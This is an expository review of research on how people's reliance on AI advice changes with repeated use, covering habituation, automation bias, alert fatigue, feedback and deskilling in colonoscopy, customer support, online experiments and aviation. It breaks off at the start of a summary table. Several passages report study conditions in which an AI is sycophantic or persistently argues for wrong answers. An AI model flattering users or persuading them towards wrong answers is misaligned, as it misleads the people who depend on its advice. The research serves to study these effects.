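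*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) compares people by whether they had advice on all their earlier cases and whether they have it on the current one. Suppose a hospital compares four such groups of doctors at the end of the same year and finds these rates of correct decisions.

| | No advice today | Advice today |
|---|---|---|
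| Never had advice before | 70% | 78% |
| Had advice all year | 67% | 74% |

The immediate effect is the change when a person receives advice for the first time, here 78 − 70 = +8 points. The habituation effect is the difference between advised people with long exposure and people advised for the first time, 74 − 78 = −4. The sum of these two is the global effect, 74 − 70 = +4, which compares having advice throughout with never having it. The skilling effect compares people whose advice has been withdrawn with people who never had any, 67 − 70 = −3.

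In symbols, let Y(past, today) be the average outcome, with 1 for advice and 0 for none:

immediate effect: δ = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

habituation effect: Δ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

global effect: τ = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = δ + Δ

skilling effect: λ = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

A one-session study of these doctors would measure only the +8, which is correct for the first day but twice the benefit the hospital gets after a year. A one-session study can also understate the benefit. If accuracy fell from 70 to 66 per cent on first use and reached 75 per cent after long use, the immediate effect would be −4, the habituation effect +9 and the global effect +5. A hospital that relied on the one-session result would reject a useful tool. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that doctors in this second case should practise with the software before using it on patients.

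Researchers have to measure all four groups at the same time, because a benefit can shrink for reasons unrelated to habituation. Suppose the gain from advice was 8 points in January and is 4 in December. If doctors using the software for the first time in December also gain only 4 points, perhaps because the cases have become easier, there is no habituation effect. If these new users still gain 8 points, the 4-point drop among the long-term users comes from long use.

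Different changes in a person can produce the same habituation effect. In the example, doctors who lose the software score 3 points below those who never had it, so some of the −4 may come from weaker judgement rather than a different use of the advice. Most trials cannot separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour under repeated exposure.

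### The same loss from opposite causes

Wang and Baiocchi model three processes that could produce a habituation effect: growing automation bias, alert fatigue and calibrated reliance. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A machine gives a yes-or-no recommendation on 100 cases and is right on 75. A doctor using it for the first time follows 65 of the correct recommendations and rejects 13 of the 25 wrong ones, so 78 of the doctor's decisions are right.

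| | Correct advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 65 | 13 | 77 | 78 |
| After growing automation bias | 72 | 2 | 95 | 74 |
| After alert fatigue | 58 | 16 | 67 | 74 |
| After learning calibrated reliance | 70 | 17 | 78 | 87 |

This doctor loses 4 points with either automation bias or alert fatigue, but automation bias calls for more scepticism and alert fatigue for less. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out which is the cause. Where the right answers are known, an organisation can also count separately how often its staff follow good and bad advice. The total number of recommendations followed can mislead on its own, because the doctor with calibrated reliance follows only one more than at first but gets nine more cases right.

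### Growing automation bias

In the model of automation bias, the person needs to observe only that advice keeps appearing. Each exposure makes agreement more likely, and no feedback is necessary:

probability of agreeing = q + a + b × S

Here q is the probability that the person would agree with the machine without seeing its advice, a is the change in that probability when they first see the advice, and b is the strength of the habit. S is the share of earlier cases that came with advice, weighted towards recent cases. If q is 0.70, a is 0.10 and b is 0.15, agreement starts at 80 per cent and approaches 95 per cent as S approaches 1.

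More agreement with AI advice can improve accuracy. Following every recommendation lowers accuracy only for someone who was doing better than the AI, as the doctor above was. People with AI advice usually do worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. When the AI is better, deferring to it more could make them more accurate. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, agreement increases for right and wrong advice alike, so accuracy improves whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In practice, agreement may increase in the cases where human checking was most useful.

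Automation researchers have studied the loss of checking for decades. They call it complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little and missing its failures as a result. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided early experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Complacency therefore depended on having other tasks to do. Most advice experiments give participants no other tasks, so they may well underestimate how much checking declines at work.

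According to research summarised in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a scale for measuring the tendency to become complacent, complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In later flight simulations that ran over three sessions, monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system.

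Checking less can be sensible when a machine is accurate. If a check takes a minute and the machine errs once in 1,000 cases, a person spends almost 17 hours checking for every error found. That may be worthwhile to catch a missed cancer but not a misspelt address. Checking less becomes dangerous if the error rate rises and nobody notices, or if the rare errors have serious consequences.

A visible failure makes people check AI output more carefully, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, several participants said they had checked later tasks more carefully after noticing or hearing about a failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. Participants also checked less when time was limited, the stakes were low or the AI had written too much code to inspect efficiently. In a driving experiment reported in *How Can I Trust You?*, trust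 fell after the automation failed but was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended. The experiment had only 20 people in each group and measured trust over seconds, so it provides little evidence of how long hospital staff would stay wary after a serious mistake.

### Alert fatigue

In Wang and Baiocchi's model of alert fatigue, a person who sees that a recommendation was wrong becomes less willing to follow the next ones. The equation is the same, except that S is now the recent share of cases with wrong advice and b is negative. If 20 per cent of the advice is wrong and b is −0.5, agreement falls from 80 towards 70 per cent. This effect requires quick feedback, because the person must know that the advice was wrong before the next decision.

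Clinicians' responses to software alerts suggest that people can tire of advice even when they get little feedback on it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. These clinicians had received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19 per cent of the reminders, while the group overall accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug warnings.

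Ancker and colleagues tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded, with too many to tell the useful ones from the rest, or because they become desensitised as they see the same alert month after month. The evidence favoured overload. For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower in relative terms. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20 per cent of them, an otherwise similar clinician with four would accept about 14 per cent. That is 0.60 accepted reminders per visit for the first clinician and 0.56 for the second, so the extra reminder adds an interruption but no more action.

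About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year, and each 5-percentage-point rise in that share was also associated with a 10 per cent lower acceptance rate. A clinician who dismissed a reminder in March because the patient had refused the vaccine knows when it reappears in June that it is still no use, without waiting for a medical outcome.

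Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking how 46 clinicians responded to six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance did not decline over the months. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. One possible reason is that a vaccination reminder helps the patient in the room, while a recruitment alert mainly helps a researcher.

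The study compared clinicians without randomly assigning how many reminders they received. Clinicians who receive many reminders tend to have sicker patients and so less time for each reminder, although Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses. The records also don't show which alerts should have been accepted. Still, the study gives a reason to distinguish overload from habituation. If a clinic introduces ten alerts at once, overload begins on the first day, and researchers could measure it in a laboratory by varying the number of alerts per case.

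*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, covers 48 studies of alerts from these devices and classes the effects as mainly negative in 30. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and in some cases to switch them off.

### Learning calibrated reliance

A person with calibrated reliance follows the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, calibration grows with every exposure, but the model doesn't include how the person learns to tell good advice from bad. To learn this, the person must observe something that distinguishes the two, such as the difficulty of the case, a conflict with other evidence or the eventual outcome, and update their beliefs about when the machine fails.

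Sometimes people need little experience to use an aid selectively. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave students an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and told them so. In one task, the students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They typically got about 95 per cent of the easy displays right and 52 per cent of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the aid only on the hard ones. The students did use it selectively. The task made this easier than most work does, because they could see how difficult a display was and the aid was equally accurate on both kinds.

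Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed people for longer, with 201 online participants searching for housing in three sessions within a week. Each task described a tenant's needs, such as a maximum rent, and only one of 12 homes met them all. Participants could search by hand or ask a system for a suggestion, which they could check against the list of needs. The suggestions within a session were either all correct or all wrong, and each of eight groups had a different sequence of correct and wrong sessions. The table shows how many of those who looked at a suggestion submitted it.

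| Advice in the three sessions | First task | Last task |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 35% | 89% |
| Wrong, right, right | 7% | 72% |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 12% | 73% |
| Right, right, wrong | 41% | 11% |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 44% | 21% |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0% | 14% |

By the last task, participants mostly accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, whatever advice they had seen before. Even after two sessions of bad advice, participants accepted good advice 73 per cent of the time, so experience with a reliable system can't explain all of the improvement. Practice at checking the homes probably helped too. The percentages are rough because each group had 24 to 26 people and not everyone opened the suggestions. In the group that always received bad advice, only about seven people looked at the last suggestion.

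First impressions had more effect on what participants said about the system than on whether they accepted its advice. People who received good advice only in the first session reported more trust, averaged over the week, than those who received it only in the last. A researcher using only questionnaires would have concluded that a bad start does lasting damage, but participants who had a bad start still accepted good suggestions later.

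Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, had 401 people make financial predictions outside the laboratory for 18 days, with advice from either a person or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's advice less than the person's. This penalty followed a logarithmic curve, changing a lot in the first days and much less later. A single-session study would therefore measure the penalty while it was changing fastest.

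Patricia Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across the thesis's studies, early experiences could anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over- or underreliance. As participants became familiar with a system, they grew more tolerant of its errors. This may be reasonable if a person had expected perfection, but it would be a mistake if the system had become less accurate.

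With repeated use, the weight of advice can also understate the AI's influence. *The Confidence Equation*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes an experiment in which people estimated credit over three sessions. With experience, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and their accuracy improved. The person in the house-price example finished at $320,000 after advice of $360,000, with a weight of 0.33. Suppose that after some weeks the same person starts at $340,000, sees the same advice and finishes at $345,000. The weight falls to 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25, even though the final answer is closer to the AI's, because the AI had already influenced the first estimate.

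### What feedback adds

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people need feedback to learn how reliable an adviser is. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

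Participants who received feedback went on to follow a consistently helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 per cent, but the difference was not reliable. Participants couldn't tell from the arguments alone that the unhelpful assistant had been wrong every time.

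Even feedback didn't fully protect participants from bad advice. Everyone in the first experiment received feedback, and over the first four questions they became less likely to accept an unhelpful assistant's answer. But on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded 61 per cent. An adviser that is always wrong and argues as persuasively as it can is an extreme case. Most workplace systems are usually right, which gives people fewer errors to learn from.

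In a meta-analysis, Berger and colleagues grouped effect sizes for synergy by whether participants received outcome feedback and whether the AI explained its advice. The table gives Hedges' g with 95 per cent credible intervals, which show the range of values that are plausible under the statistical model.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), 98 effect sizes | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), 272 effect sizes |
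| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effect sizes | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effect sizes |

When the AI gave explanations, the estimated difference feedback made was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. That is about as large as the average benefit of giving people AI. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues think that people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. A radiologist who sees which part of an image the software relied on, and later gets the biopsy result, may discover that the software often errs near the edge of the image. Without the biopsy result, the explanation may only make the software's advice more convincing.

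These comparisons are correlational because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may therefore have had higher synergy for other reasons, such as easier tasks. The direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues added each factor from the original meta-analysis to their models. But the positive estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero, so it is much less certain than the negative estimate for explanations without feedback.

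If feedback helps, averages over a whole session understate what people can eventually achieve, because they include the early trials. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues found data on individual trials, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

Feedback can also make people worse at using advice. Liang and colleagues describe an older experiment by Hal Arkes and others in which participants predicted which students had earned honours. A simple rule based on grades was right 70 per cent of the time, and the instructions warned that people who tried to beat it did worse. Most participants tried to beat it anyway, and they departed from the rule more often when they received feedback. The feedback repeatedly showed them the rule's errors but gave them no way to predict the next one. Someone who overrides such a rule at random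 in 30 per cent of cases is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

People also learn whatever the feedback rewards, which may not be accuracy or the public good. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as competing firms that received biased recommendations. In a game where the lowest price won everything, advice to charge more raised prices at first. But participants who followed it lost to cheaper rivals, and over ten rounds prices fell back towards the competitive level. In another game, advice to produce less had a lasting influence. It raised everyone's profits when enough participants followed it.

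### Late and selective feedback at work

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why the quick, clear feedback in their experiments is rare elsewhere. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear. A business can fail for many reasons besides the advice its owner followed, so the outcome is weak evidence of how good the adviser was. In some disputes, nobody ever establishes who was right.

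A further difficulty in organisations is that the decision often determines which outcomes staff see. Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse 100 loans, and 60 of the applicants would have repaid. If the bank follows the advice, its staff never discover those 60 errors, but they do see defaults on loans the model recommended. They may conclude that the model is too lenient when it is far too strict. A similar problem arises in cancer screening. A biopsy soon shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, but a tumour that both the software and the radiologist miss may go undetected until it causes symptoms.

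Even unbiased feedback can be too sparse. If a doctor learns the outcome of one case in ten, and the software errs in one case in twenty, the doctor will on average see one error in every 200 cases. That is enough to form an impression of the software but hardly enough to learn which kinds of case it gets wrong.

Under these conditions, calibrated reliance is the least likely of the three processes to develop by itself, because it needs evidence about when the machine fails. Automation bias can grow without any feedback, and clinicians can tire of a reminder as soon as they recognise it. An organisation can supply some of the missing evidence, as Penda did when its managers told clinicians how often they had left serious alerts unresolved, but that feedback did not show whether the software had been right.

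### Weeks and years of use

Recent studies that follow people for weeks mostly concern personal advice rather than professional decisions. *Tailored to you* (2026) used daily surveys to study personalisation of an AI system, and found that sustained exposure affected how competent and useful people thought the AI was more than personalisation did. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. The gap between people's willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask an AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

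Feeling understood seemed to explain much of that shift, while greater certainty did not. People may therefore return to an adviser because they enjoy the conversation, regardless of how accurate the adviser is, a possibility that Wang and Baiocchi's models leave out. The trial measured how inclined people were to ask for advice, but not whether they followed good advice more than bad. Reliance based on enjoyment would be less of a concern for a radiology department that chose its software for accuracy than for a bank whose customers chat with an AI adviser.

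There is less evidence from longer professional use. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* is based on interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. Interviews can show what experienced users care about, but not how often they followed the system or what they would have done without it. Zara's pricing records and Virginia's sentencing data cover years of decisions, but other conditions also changed as users gained experience.

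Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of repeated exposure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a single, openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moves people's opinions by 20 points on a 100-point scale. Multiplying that by eight weekly conversations would give a shift of 160 points, which is impossible on that scale.

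A longer study of a different treatment wouldn't show whether persuasion weakens with repetition. Suppose a chatbot argues covertly, only when a user raises the topic, and moves opinions by 2 points in eight weeks. If an open conversation had a larger effect, the difference wouldn't show that repetition weakens persuasion, because the covert arguments may have been weaker from the start. Researchers would have to repeat the same open conversation with the same people to find out.

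## What happens to judgement when the advice is taken away

People who use AI advice every day sometimes have to work without it, because the software fails, a case falls outside what it covers, or a hospital changes supplier. Their unaided skill also matters while the software is running, because a radiologist who can no longer read a scan alone would have difficulty noticing that the software has misread it.

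Scores achieved with advice are a poor guide to how well people decide without it. Suppose an AI is right on 90 per cent of cases. A doctor follows it on 80 per cent of them, regardless of whether the advice is good, and decides the rest alone with 75 per cent accuracy. The doctor's overall score is 87 per cent, 12 points higher than on the cases decided alone.

score with advice = 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 75 = 87 per cent

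If the doctor's own accuracy falls from 75 to 60 per cent, the score with advice falls only from 87 to 84. If the doctor also starts following the AI on 95 per cent of cases, the score rises to 88.5, so the hospital's figures improve even though the doctor has become less accurate without advice. Learning can be just as hard to see. If the doctor's own accuracy had instead risen to 85 per cent, and the doctor had followed the AI as often as at first, the score would have risen only from 87 to 89.

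Researchers have to test people without the advice. Ideally, they compare these people's scores with those of people who never had the advice, and the difference is the skilling effect. Many studies instead use the same people's earlier scores for comparison.

### Why unaided skill might fall or grow

The most familiar worry is that people who rely on advice lose practice. A doctor who waits for software to point out polyps gets less practice at finding them, and unused skills tend to fade.

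People may also keep the skill but make less effort. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study of endoscopists started much of the current debate, suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when polyp-detection software was on. AI may also change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ten minutes of unaided work feels like a burden to someone used to getting an answer in seconds.

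A third danger is that people learn the software's mistakes. If the software always labels a certain harmless shadow a tumour, its users may keep doing so after the software is taken away. But they can also learn from its good advice, especially if that advice contains something they didn't already know.

Each of these processes should produce a different pattern. Reduced effort can appear within minutes and may disappear once people accept that they will get no help. The effects of lost practice should build up over months and take further practice to reverse. Copied errors should be concentrated in the cases that the machine gets wrong, and learning should be greatest among people who had the most to learn.

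### Colonoscopy before and after AI arrived

The best-known evidence of deskilling at work comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. The centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the software was automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

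In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower.

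Nobody randomly assigned doctors to receive the software, so the result depends on the two periods being otherwise alike. One important difference is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

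In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers differences between the patients a major concern despite the statistical adjustment. Zhou also notes that the records lack withdrawal times (how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out). Without them, the records cannot show whether the doctors looked for less time or looked as long and saw less. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates were partly due to luck.

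The examinations with AI are a further reason for caution. An earlier randomised trial found that this device raised detection by a relative 20 per cent or so. An increase of that size from 28.4 per cent would give about 34 per cent, but the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients when the AI was on. Either they had become worse at working both with and without the software, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Fewer adenomas would explain at least part of the fall in unaided detection.

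If the deskilling is real, it also affects how to read trials of AI. Many trials have the same doctors work with and without the software and treat the difference as the benefit of adopting it. In the notation of Wang and Baiocchi, such a trial compares exposed people on advised and unadvised cases, which gives

Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) = τ − λ

where τ is the global effect and λ the skilling effect. When λ is negative, subtracting it makes the benefit look larger than it is. With the Polish figures, and the earlier period standing in for doctors who never had AI, τ is 25.3 − 28.4 = −3.1 points and λ is −6.0. A trial run only in the second period would have credited the software with a gain of 2.9 points, although detection was lower than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the benefit in published trials. Zhou replies that one would first have to check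 whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI, which is right, since the problem arises only if they had.

### Colonoscopy after the software is removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor was to perform at least 100 before receiving AI, 100 with it and 100 after its removal. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

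| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. They seemed to keep part of the gain afterwards, mostly because doctors with high detection rates performed more of the examinations in the last phase. After adjustment for this, their odds of finding a polyp in that phase were 3 per cent higher than at the start (interval from 21 per cent lower to 34 per cent higher). Among the experienced doctors, the odds were 7 per cent lower (interval from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher).

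These intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent, but not a smaller one. The Polish interval includes falls as small as 11 per cent, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because only the Polish doctors were still using AI. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore disappear once people get used to working without AI again, which would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of skill.

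The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, the ones AI most often helps doctors find. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, found per examination did not change. Both results could be right if doctors who have used AI miss more small growths but no more large ones. The Norwegian trial also had no group that never used AI, and the less experienced doctors were still learning. Their examinations in the last phase came on average 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling.

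A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a single hospital in Japan that put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the AI arrived and stayed about the same among the others. The study was not randomised, and doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

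Adenoma detection may also be the wrong measure of skill. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that the Japanese doctors found more invasive cancers without AI, 31 against 16 in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answers that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the software to have much effect on whether doctors saw them, so the patients in the two groups probably differed. Okumura's explanation seems more likely, but all these studies could miss a doctor who kept finding adenomas in the same share of patients while getting worse at spotting the few lesions that matter most.

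### Learning to look with AI

Doctors who train with AI have no established skill to lose, and a small study from Kraków suggests that the AI does not stop them from developing one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with polyp-detection software and three who had trained without it. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent.

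The AI-trained doctors also typically spent nine minutes withdrawing the camera, compared with eight for the others. Orzeszko and colleagues think they had learned from frequent alerts during training to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. If so, they kept the habit without the software. But withdrawal times were missing for 38 per cent of patients.

The result is less precise than the 6,000 patients suggest, because only six doctors took part. Their training was not randomly assigned, and one unusually careful doctor could account for much of a five-point gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, confirms that less experienced doctors find more adenomas while using AI. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

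### Support agents during outages

The strongest workplace evidence of learning comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examines agents who solve customers' technical problems by chat. An AI system suggested replies, which the agents could copy, rewrite or ignore. It raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15 per cent on average, with a gain of 36 per cent for the least skilled fifth and none for the most skilled fifth.

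Agents with AI did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six. But the newcomers may just have been passing on the AI's good suggestions, which is why Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond avoid the term "learning curve".

Software outages helped distinguish between the two explanations. When the system unexpectedly failed, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. The gain was greater for those who had used it longer and those who had followed its suggestions more closely. Neither agents nor managers chose when the system failed, so the outages are a better test than comparing agents who like the tool with agents who switch it off.

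This evidence has limits. Agents who follow suggestions closely may be keener to improve and might have learned more from any kind of help. During an outage, agents also expect the tool to return soon, so their performance can't show whether the gain would last for months. The findings are also hard to compare with the colonoscopy studies, because productivity in this job depends heavily on speed, while those studies measure whether doctors notice something.

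The agents probably learned because the tool gave them answers they could reuse. It had picked up patterns from the chats of many workers, including the best ones, so a newcomer could read a good explanation, send it and remember it for the next customer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that less skilled agents changed their wording most after the tool arrived, and that their chats became more like those of skilled agents. The best agents had little to learn from suggestions based on their own methods. With the AI on, they resolved slightly fewer chats and their customers were slightly less satisfied, perhaps because they accepted suggestions instead of thinking of better answers.

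### Experiments that remove the tool

Workplace studies rarely have a comparison group that never used AI. Experiments can create one by random assignment, though usually for a very short time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked with a chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem.

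| Unaided test | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers. The second experiment removed this bias by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

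Liu and colleagues emphasise the loss of persistence, but skipping can't explain the whole result. In each experiment, the extra problems skipped by people who had used AI amount to about half of the gap in correct answers. Even if they would have solved all of those, the rest of the gap comes from their making more mistakes on the problems they attempted.

The second experiment also recorded how people used the chatbot. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores before the AI appeared, but they chose how to use it, so people less interested in the task may have been more likely to ask for answers.

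"Deskilling" is a slightly misleading word for these results, because the difference between the groups includes what the comparison group learned by practising. That group practised on every problem, while someone who copied 11 answers about fractions missed 11 chances to do so. Participants' pay also didn't depend on correct answers. A doctor whose software fails during an examination has far better reasons to keep trying than an online participant who has just lost the AI's help, so the effect on persistence may well be smaller at work.

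In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, or with only their books and notes. Both chatbot groups did much better during practice than the group without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent below those who had never had one. This loss largely disappeared among students who had used the hint-giving version. Students learning a skill differ from professionals who already have it, but the result makes it more credible that the hints themselves protected Liu and colleagues' participants.

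These tests came soon after practice, so Liu and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the effect lasts even an hour. They cite a randomised experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a longer-lasting loss.

### Errors that outlast the advice

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop receiving its advice. Participants judged whether images of simulated tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was systematically wrong about one kind of image. When they later worked without the AI, they still made that mistake more often than participants who had never seen its recommendations.

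Average scores can miss this kind of harm. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases, 10 of which are of a type the AI always gets wrong. Before using the AI, the doctor gets 63 of the 90 ordinary cases and 7 of the 10 unusual ones right, 70 in all. After a year of advice, the doctor has learned from the AI's good recommendations and copied its bad ones. Without the AI, the doctor now gets 72 ordinary cases right but only 2 unusual ones, so the total has risen to 74 despite the drop on unusual cases.

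Neither the colonoscopy studies nor the study of support agents tested for this pattern. Testing for it would require a list of the software's typical errors and enough unaided cases of each kind. Professionals may be less vulnerable than Vicente and Matute's participants, who were not experts in the task and had only the instructions to check the advice against. But professionals might see biased recommendations for years, rather than for minutes as in the experiment.

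### Pilots after years of automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they offer evidence over much longer periods. In an experiment published by Stephen Casner and colleagues in 2014, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

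Pilots who reported letting their minds wander while the automation was flying had more of these problems. This is a correlation in a small group, but the pattern resembles the difference between asking a chatbot for hints and asking it for answers. In both cases, people who kept thinking about the task did better once they had to work without help.

Hand-flying skills can fade too. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested more than 100 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and reported in 2016 that recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. Long-haul captains, who have many flying hours but make few landings, did worse than pilots on short routes. This result needn't contradict Casner and colleagues, because a skill can become measurably less precise and still be good enough.

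The comparison with AI advice is imperfect because an autopilot carries out the task itself, while a doctor using polyp-detection software still moves the camera and makes the decision. Advice that leaves the person more to do should erode skill more slowly. Pilots must also pass regular simulator checks, unlike most users of AI advice. Neither study had a group that had never flown with automation. The findings do suggest that an organisation should test each part of a job separately, since a pilot who still lands smoothly may no longer keep track of where the aircraft is.

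### Exposure, timing and expertise

The table sets out the main differences between the studies of AI.

| Study | People | Exposure | Time of unaided test | Unaided performance |
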